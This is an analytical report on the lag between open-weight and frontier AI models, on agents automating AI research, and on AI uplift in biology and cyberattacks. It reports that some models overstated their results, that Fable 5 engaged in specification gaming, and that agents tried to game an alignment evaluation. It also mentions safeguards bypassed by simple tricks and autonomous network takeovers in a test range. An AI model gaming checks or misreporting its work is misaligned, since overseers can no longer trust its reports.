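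Closed models may also exist for months before anyone outside the company can test them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Published lags are measured from the release date, so they exclude this time.

The difference in ability between models can also grow even if the lag in months stays the same. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the frontier can manage tasks about a third to a half as long as the frontier model can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would reduce that to between a fifth and two-fifths.

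### Why it may be shorter

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A determined user could write better instructions, supply better tools or let the model work for longer. In a study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that would take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but a large token budget is easier to afford with cheap open-weight models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the same study put open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed models.

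### How distillation affects the lag

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions, keeping the best answers and training its own model on them. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's outputs this way to improve Kimi K3. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress is due to distillation.

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so any collection of Claude's outputs would be largely missing answers to them. Kimi K3 could have learned programming from Claude without learning to write exploits. This fits the results well, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot put less effort into hacking. GLM-5.3's exploits also suggest that a developer can give a model hacking ability without examples from closed models.

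If distillation is important, the lag should be shortest for abilities that frontier companies sell to everyone, and longer for those they block or limit to selected users. These companies can also make copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide their models' written reasoning, which is especially useful to copy.

The US government has tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to about nine. The 93-day lag Raschka measured the following week does not show this increase yet, but new chip rules would affect models still in training before those already released.

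### Who will keep publishing weights?

The lag stays short only if someone who can train a strong model releases its weights. Few developers can train one, and some that used to publish their best work have become less open. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, although its Llama models had been among the best-known open-weight models. Google released its Gemma 4 models in April but had not released a successor series by late November.

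Other developers have begun publishing weights. Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and it immediately became the best American open-weight model. But on 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights a year or two earlier, open-weight models would probably have been about six months behind the frontier that day instead of three.

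A developer might stop publishing its models because it wants to earn more from its best one, because its government forbids it, or because the model seems too dangerous. If all developers stopped, the lag would grow by a day every day, but everything they had already published would stay in circulation, and people would keep finding better ways to use it.

### When will today's best models run at home?

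A model small enough for a home computer gives its user the most privacy, since no host can see the requests. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with the best that fit on one gaming graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models lagged by an average of 6.3 months on a combined index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a website where users vote for the better of two answers.

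The card's memory limits the size of the model because it has to hold the model's weights, a working record of the conversation and supporting software. Epoch allowed 0.54 bytes for each weight, 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than gigabytes) for the record and 2 GiB for the software. With just under 30 GiB available, the card can run a model with about 40 billion weights, a seventieth of Kimi K3's size. These figures assume fairly short conversations. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens would need about 15 GiB for its record, leaving room for only about 25 billion weights.

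Epoch's trend comes closest to a dated forecast for ordinary devices. If it still holds, sometime between June and December 2027 a model running on one gaming card will match the best public model of early December 2026. This assumes that small models keep improving as quickly as they did up to August 2025, that developers keep publishing them and that test scores reflect real ability. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer. Matching that model on an ordinary laptop, which has less memory than a gaming card, would take longer still.

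More recent results suggest the later end of that range is more realistic. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is based on a model with 35 billion weights, which would just fit on the card. In February 2026, it scored 144.9 on Epoch's index, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, which had come out ten months earlier. In November, according to Tom's Hardware, two of the best models that people can often run at home each scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores don't convert directly into months, but the home models were further behind Kimi than Kimi was behind Claude.

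Straight-line forecasts of how soon open-weight models will catch up have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin extended a line through the shrinking lag on one index in *Prediction* and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that day, the best open-weight model was three months behind on Raschka's measure and far too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

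## How much skill does it take to build an AI system, and is that falling?

People who download a finished model benefit from its developers' skill without having to learn those skills themselves. They still need some know-how of their own to build a model or change one substantially. In 2022 that work usually required a team of specialists. By 2026, AI agents could do most of the engineering, but they were much worse at deciding what to try and judging whether it had worked.

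### What a developer has to know

The work has five main parts. Newcomers can learn some of each part by reading, while the rest is tacit knowledge.

| Part of the work | What a newcomer can read or download | What mostly comes with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Papers, though the largest companies now publish little about their best methods | Choosing which idea to test, and knowing when to give up on it |
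| Large-scale engineering | Free software for training on many chips at once | Finding out why a run on thousands of chips has gone wrong |
| Data preparation | Public datasets and some recipes for filtering them | Judging which data will help before paying for a full run |
| Fine-tuning | Tutorials, free tools and worked examples | Choosing examples and rewards that don't teach something unwanted |
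| Safety testing | Public tests and some companies' results | Thinking of faults that no existing test covers |

Large-scale engineering is especially hard to learn outside the few organisations that have large clusters of chips, because people can practise it only on those clusters. Fine-tuning is easier to learn, because a beginner can make a mistake on a small model, see the result the same day and try again.

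Tacit knowledge spreads much faster once someone turns it into software. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin repeats an AI researcher's remark that some tasks that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would take an afternoon today, partly because of shared code libraries. But Wiblin adds that these tools have only kept overall progress roughly constant, because the remaining problems are harder. So the skill needed to get a particular result can fall a long way while the skill needed at the frontier stays high.

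### Reproducing GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020, but did not release the weights. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the researcher Ben Cottier studied how long other developers took to build something similar. The study covers nine models, including GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned to predict text, used all its weights for every prediction and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

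DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's release. Meta was the first to copy GPT-3 deliberately, publishing OPT-175B 23 months after the release. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried without success. Cottier was 85% confident that in those two years, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, sometimes in partnership with a university or a state body.

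Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run used $12 million of compute, well above the $4.6 million that Pilz and colleagues give. Trial runs and other experiments brought his estimate of the total to about $49 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, he estimated $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total. Meta also needed a core team of only 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Better chips explain part of the fall in cost, and the work had become technically easier because other researchers had published methods and software.

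Money could partly make up for a lack of skill. Cottier thought that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and equipment to reproduce GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team could afford more failures and less efficient training, and would need only about four people who together had two years' full-time experience training models with at least a billion weights. On these rough figures, a team among the best in the world saved about $8 million. But if the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, the less experienced team could do the same work a year later for under $2 million.

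Compute was the largest obstacle in Cottier's cases, followed by expertise. Data mattered much less, and most of the necessary ideas were public. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, but had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped others up most, ahead of donated compute and free software. Cottier guessed that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have taken another six months to make the same discoveries, with a range of one to 18 months. Knowing that a method works is thus a valuable part of the skill, and a single announcement can spread that knowledge widely.

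In 2022, even running a large model took considerable skill. Cottier estimated that a top computer science graduate who had taken a course on deep learning for language would need three months, working independently, to get BLOOM running. BLOOM is an open-weight model about as large as GPT-3. Today, customers of hosting companies can use a much better model within minutes.

### What one person can do with AI agents

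An experiment from mid-2026 shows how much of the engineering a person can now hand over to an AI agent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 two research projects. For each project, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for renting chips.

The agent reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. In one project, it repeated its main experiment on open-weight models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. Each repetition used about seven hours of chip time, which would cost about $21 at a rent of $3 an hour. It spent only about $1,000 of its AI budget on that project and $1,200 on the other.

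The researchers had to repair only one fault, in the software that ran the agent. They also supplied passwords, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand, nine had expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

The agent adapted a small model, which is far easier than training a large one from scratch, as Meta's 11 specialists did. But a downstream developer would otherwise need an engineer to do this kind of work.

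Agents are also getting better at post-training. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small language model and a fixed amount of time to improve it. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *ImportAI 449* that scores rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 in about six months. He expects that within two years AI models will be able to find an open-weight model and improve it for a chosen purpose without help.

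OpenAI has already delegated some of this work to a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the larger model worked from fairly vague instructions. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page safety and capability report on the models doesn't mention the autonomous post-training.

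### Can AI supply the research skill?

The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment was much worse at research than at engineering. In each of two projects, it had to answer the main question of a paper that human researchers had written but not yet made public, so it could not look up their findings. Those researchers graded the agent's versions as if for a leading AI conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

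The agent's first ideas were similar to the human researchers'. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets, took the poor results as proof that the ideas were wrong, and gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. In one project it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It finished both projects with more than half its AI budget unspent, although it had been encouraged to use the rest.

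When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes. But the study covered only two questions, the graders knew AI had written the papers, and companies have since released stronger models.

Epoch AI used a test with a clearer measure of success. Its *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in getting an idea to work, which takes know-how that papers often leave out.

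Agents do much better when they can try many small changes and a program scores each one. One such task is to train a network as quickly as possible to recognise objects in small pictures with 94% accuracy. Fable 5 beat the existing record, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, while older models made only shallow changes. Fable 5 was also good at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

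These gains have mostly come from applying known ideas well. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models without internet access try to speed up the training of a small language model. The better models chose better experiments and were more careful with noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a piece of code used in AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions. Expert engineers said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". People made the deeper improvements, such as the Muon training method, which cut the NanoGPT speedrun from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024.

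Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly, using cases where its staff thought they had chosen the wrong direction. It found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Wiblin points out that it's easier to beat people when looking only at their mistakes. In cases where the staff thought they had chosen well, the model suggested something better only 20% of the time, and AI systems did the judging. Even so, a beginner might gain a lot from a model that improves on an expert's good decisions that often.

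### How much faster does AI make the experts?

AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best outside evidence of such a speedup. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

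METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

The employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

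If people really are 12 times as productive while models improve only twice as fast, something else must be holding the research back. The most likely constraint is chips, because faster programmers still have to wait for experiments to run. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

For now, most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI assisting researchers, who still direct the work. Some of the models they use are unreleased, so the company's experts get help that outsiders can't buy. METR's small pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives some idea of how much a better model matters. It randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 while they tried to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight. AI can therefore make beginners more skilled and still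 leave them far behind experts who have better AI.

Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, some of the most valuable know-how in AI is no longer tacit, and only secrecy stops other developers from reading and using it. A leak or a departing employee could then spread it much faster than years of practice would.

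### More output without more understanding

Competence includes being able to tell when a system does not do what its makers intend. Agents can give a team a working model and a confident report even if nobody on the team knows enough to check them. Epoch AI's researchers could tell that the two models had overstated their results because they knew how well the human method worked. A beginner without that knowledge might have believed the report. Similarly, the founder of Moltbook missed an elementary flaw in its code, all of which AI had written.

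Theoretical computer science faces the same problem. The programme committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so the conference has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

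Each of the previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. The number of people who understand the subject well is very unlikely to have doubled in a year, so submissions have almost certainly grown faster than expertise. But the count doesn't show how many authors fail to understand their own papers, and many of the additional papers may be good, since AI has recently settled some of the field's most famous problems.

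Theorists can also often use a computer to check every step of a proof, so a result can be right even if its author doesn't understand it. AI developers have no program that can confirm a new model will behave well in every situation, so they have to decide what to test and what the results mean, which requires understanding.

A regulator that looked only at finished work would find it increasingly hard to tell skilled developers from unskilled ones with good AI agents. STOC's videos are an attempt to test authors' understanding separately from their papers. An author could memorise an AI-written explanation, though live questions would make this harder.

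### Does the skill to make AI safe spread as quickly?

The skill to build AI systems will probably spread faster than the skill to make them safe. A developer who wants a more capable model can usually measure progress with a test score, and AI agents are good at raising scores. Safety is harder to measure, because tests miss faults that nobody has thought of.

Anthropic's experiment on automating alignment research supports both sides. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the company tested how well a weak model could teach a stronger one to pick the better of two chat responses. This is a small version of a problem people may face in the future, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability.

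Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and scored 0.97. By that measure, a small organisation could spend about $18,000 and buy better safety research than two specialists produced in a week.

However, the experiment used small open-weight models, and the best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that the problem suited the agents unusually well because it had a single measurable goal, which most alignment problems lack. So the parts of safety work that can be scored may spread about as fast as the skill to build AI, while the parts that depend on judgement may spread more slowly.

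Kirgis and colleagues found something similar when they had AI systems review the agent's papers. The reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agent gave all the complaints similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats. An expert would know which complaints matter and could have used such a list to save time. Because both papers were poor, the researchers also could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

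On the other hand, companies have less reason to keep safety methods secret. Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, so that others could learn from the mistake, while Anthropic withheld the details of what was speeding up its research. Basic safeguards can also spread quickly when a developer wants them. Within a few months, Z.ai's models began refusing harmful requests far more often, though simple tricks usually got past the new safeguards. This suggests that easily copied safeguards spread quickly and harder ones do not, though one company is weak evidence for a general rule.

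### When might AI do all of the research?

Forecasts of when AI could do AI research without people differ by more than a decade. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His forecast appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

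The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards this view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

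Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published the same month, he gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation, but he also saw about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029.

The disagreement is partly about how much clean, easily scored tasks reveal about messy ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than the usual benchmarks imply. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts had predicted. This is a good reason to doubt the earliest dates. But mathematics was recently a weakness of AI and is now one of its greatest strengths, so it would be unwise to assume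 that AI will take decades to develop research judgement.

If Erdil's median is right, training competent programmers is still worthwhile. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2027 could work for about nine years before full automation. Much of that work would probably be setting goals for agents and checking their output, so an examination would need to test those skills more than coding.

If Patel is right, the same student would still be at university when AI caught up with the best researchers. Most of the competence needed to build AI systems would then come from the AI, so "competent programmer" would poorly describe the person in charge. That person would still choose the goal and decide whether to release the result, choices that depend on intent and caution.

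Skill would also spread much faster. If open-weight models stayed three to eight months behind the best closed ones, anyone able to run a large open-weight model could have one that does first-rate AI research less than a year after the leading companies did. They would still need chips for its experiments. Wiblin notes that when AI makes skilled labour abundant, access to compute limits progress even more than before.

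## Do AI tools let beginners do dangerous expert work?

AI agents that supply engineering skill to people building AI might also supply it to people who want to make a weapon or break into a network. Those people would only need to use a model, not build or modify one. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people perform a task with AI than with the other tools they would have used.

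Studies compare AI with other tools because people without AI still have search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and instructional videos. A study that compared AI with no tools would overstate its effect by including what people could have learned from Wikipedia. Careful studies therefore give all participants internet access but only some of them AI. If 10% succeed with the internet alone and 15% succeed with both, the uplift is five percentage points, or a success rate 1.5 times as high.

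Uplift also depends on who uses the AI. Helping beginners increases the number of people who can do a task at all, while helping experts lets a much smaller group go further or faster. Beginners have more to learn, but experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such models would help someone with almost no laboratory experience.

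*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question so far, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

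Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The researchers set the goals but did not explain how to reach them. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

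The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, results at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The trial therefore provided no evidence that AI helped beginners complete all three tasks.

The results for individual tasks were slightly better for AI, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

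| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, whose success rate was 80% with AI and 63% without. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

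Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 steps and found that, on 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Because the steps follow one another, a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little and may not have helped at all, but it is unlikely to have tripled the success rate.

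Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. About nine people in the internet-only group produced the virus, and five of them also completed the other core tasks. If skill at one task had been unrelated to skill at another, fewer than two would have completed them all. A few beginners were evidently much better at this work than the rest, and a determined attacker might be more like them than like the average participant.

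### What forecasters had expected

Most people who forecast the results expected AI to help much more than it did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

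Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. Virologists were the least accurate, with 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard their techniques are for newcomers, although 17 people are too few to say much about virologists in general.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change is modest after such a surprising result, but reasonable, since beginners with chatbots are only one possible cause of an outbreak.

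The forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They overestimated AI once and may now be underestimating it, because models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

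### Does hands-on skill still protect against misuse?

Some of the trial's results suggest that tacit knowledge remains a barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet-only group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

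However, people were supposed to learn to grow cells from a teacher, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. Far more people failed at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was intellectual. The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners could not tell that they were wrong. A better model could correct those mistakes without any improvement in the user's manual skills, so this part of the barrier may not last.

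The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

The models it tested are now old as well. A METR researcher who helped run the trial points out that four new frontier models came out during it. He also thinks such trials may underestimate what AI can do in practice, because participants need time to learn how to use it. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. He proposes running a new trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, which is affordable for an AI company, but it occupied four people for more than a year.

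In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, but would have no eight-week deadline and could ask other people for help.

The British government's account is more alarming. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. This finding comes without a success rate, so it is hard to compare with Active Site's results. Both could be true if AI helps beginners with single tasks but seldom helps them complete a long series of tasks.

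A 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But they did worse than the AI models did alone. The beginners were therefore making the results less accurate, by asking the wrong questions or overruling correct answers.

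### Are experts the greater danger?

Some critics of the trial think it tested the wrong people. Experts can use a model's new abilities before beginners can, because experts already have the manual skills and may lack only one piece of knowledge. A trial that tests only beginners would therefore give a very late warning. Some past attackers also had advanced scientific training.

The argument for studying beginners is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but only 0.2 would be expected among its 200,000 biologists with doctorates. The two groups would be equally dangerous if each expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each beginner, which is quite possible for a task at which beginners almost always fail. As AI raises beginners' chances of success,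 they account for a larger share of the danger. People in between, such as those with a first degree in biology, are also a large group, and neither studies of beginners nor studies of experts cover them well.

Most of the evidence on experts comes from written work. In tests for its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates plan difficult virology projects. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable. The effect was larger than Active Site found among beginners, though a score for a plan is not comparable with success in the laboratory. The METR researcher wants trials of experts to begin now, but expects them to be considerably harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit and differ greatly, and success is hard to define in research nobody has done before.

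### Why computer security is different

Hacking a computer network takes no manual skill. An AI agent can type the same commands as a human hacker, see the result at once and try again thousands of times. If the model is good enough, the user may only need to state the goal.

Britain's AISI tested this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI's earlier simulations had a planned route for the attacker to find, but this one had stronger protection and no deliberate way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

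AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

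| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The models were told to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, but not how to do it. They formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models behave like this in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

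The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the public could not have used them like this. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' stronger defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. Most real companies also have larger networks that rely on cloud services.

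An error in the network's configuration also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

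*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets. However, the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also cautioned that AISI's result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He still advised organisations to reconsider their risks.

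### When the model replaces the user's skill

AISI did not measure uplift in the usual sense of how much the models would help a human attacker. In the biology trial, success depended on both the model's knowledge and the participant's ability to use it. Zero Energy had no participant, so a beginner and an expert who gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same goal and then left it alone would have had the same chance of success.

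OpenAI rates a model's hacking capability "Critical", the highest level of danger in its safety framework, if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a user gives it only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said the model had done so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out this level.

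Experts may benefit first from a model that only gives advice, because they can tell good advice from bad. But when a model does all the work, the person who could do least without it gains most. An expert may still get more out of the model, since AISI thinks a person steering it could improve the results. However, the expert's advantage is much smaller than it was when breaking into such a network took years of training.

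A beginner still has to find a model that will cooperate. OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring currently restrict public access to the capabilities AISI saw in its tests. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind in hacking, people will be able to run something similar without those safeguards during 2027. Attackers would also have to get into a real network in the first place and avoid being noticed by anyone monitoring it.

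### Documented misuse

Criminals with little technical skill were already using AI before these models came out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes someone who used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. He sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic thought he could not have made the main parts work without AI. The man who breached 14 companies in 2026 also left most of the technical work to AI agents.

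The two cases show that unskilled people can now do work that once required a programmer. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because AI companies choose which cases to publish and can see only what people do on their own services. Careful criminals, or those who use open-weight models on their own computers, are unlikely to appear in their reports. The cases also don't show how much of the damage would have happened anyway, since criminals could buy ready-made hacking tools long before chatbots existed.

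Terrorist groups have used AI too. A researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, found that it had used leading AI models since 2023 to improve its weapons and tactics and to learn from failed attacks. One former commander said AI gives accuracy, while trial and error can kill. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, which contains the researcher's account, also mentions that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, relied on Claude Code instead of a programmer for a rocket's guidance software.

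Boko Haram's members already had experience with violence, but AI seems to have helped them with technical tasks they had not mastered, much as it might help a biologist who lacks one technique. The interviews are valuable as firsthand accounts, but former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and nobody knows how well the group would have done with ordinary internet searches. None of these cases has led to a catastrophe so far.

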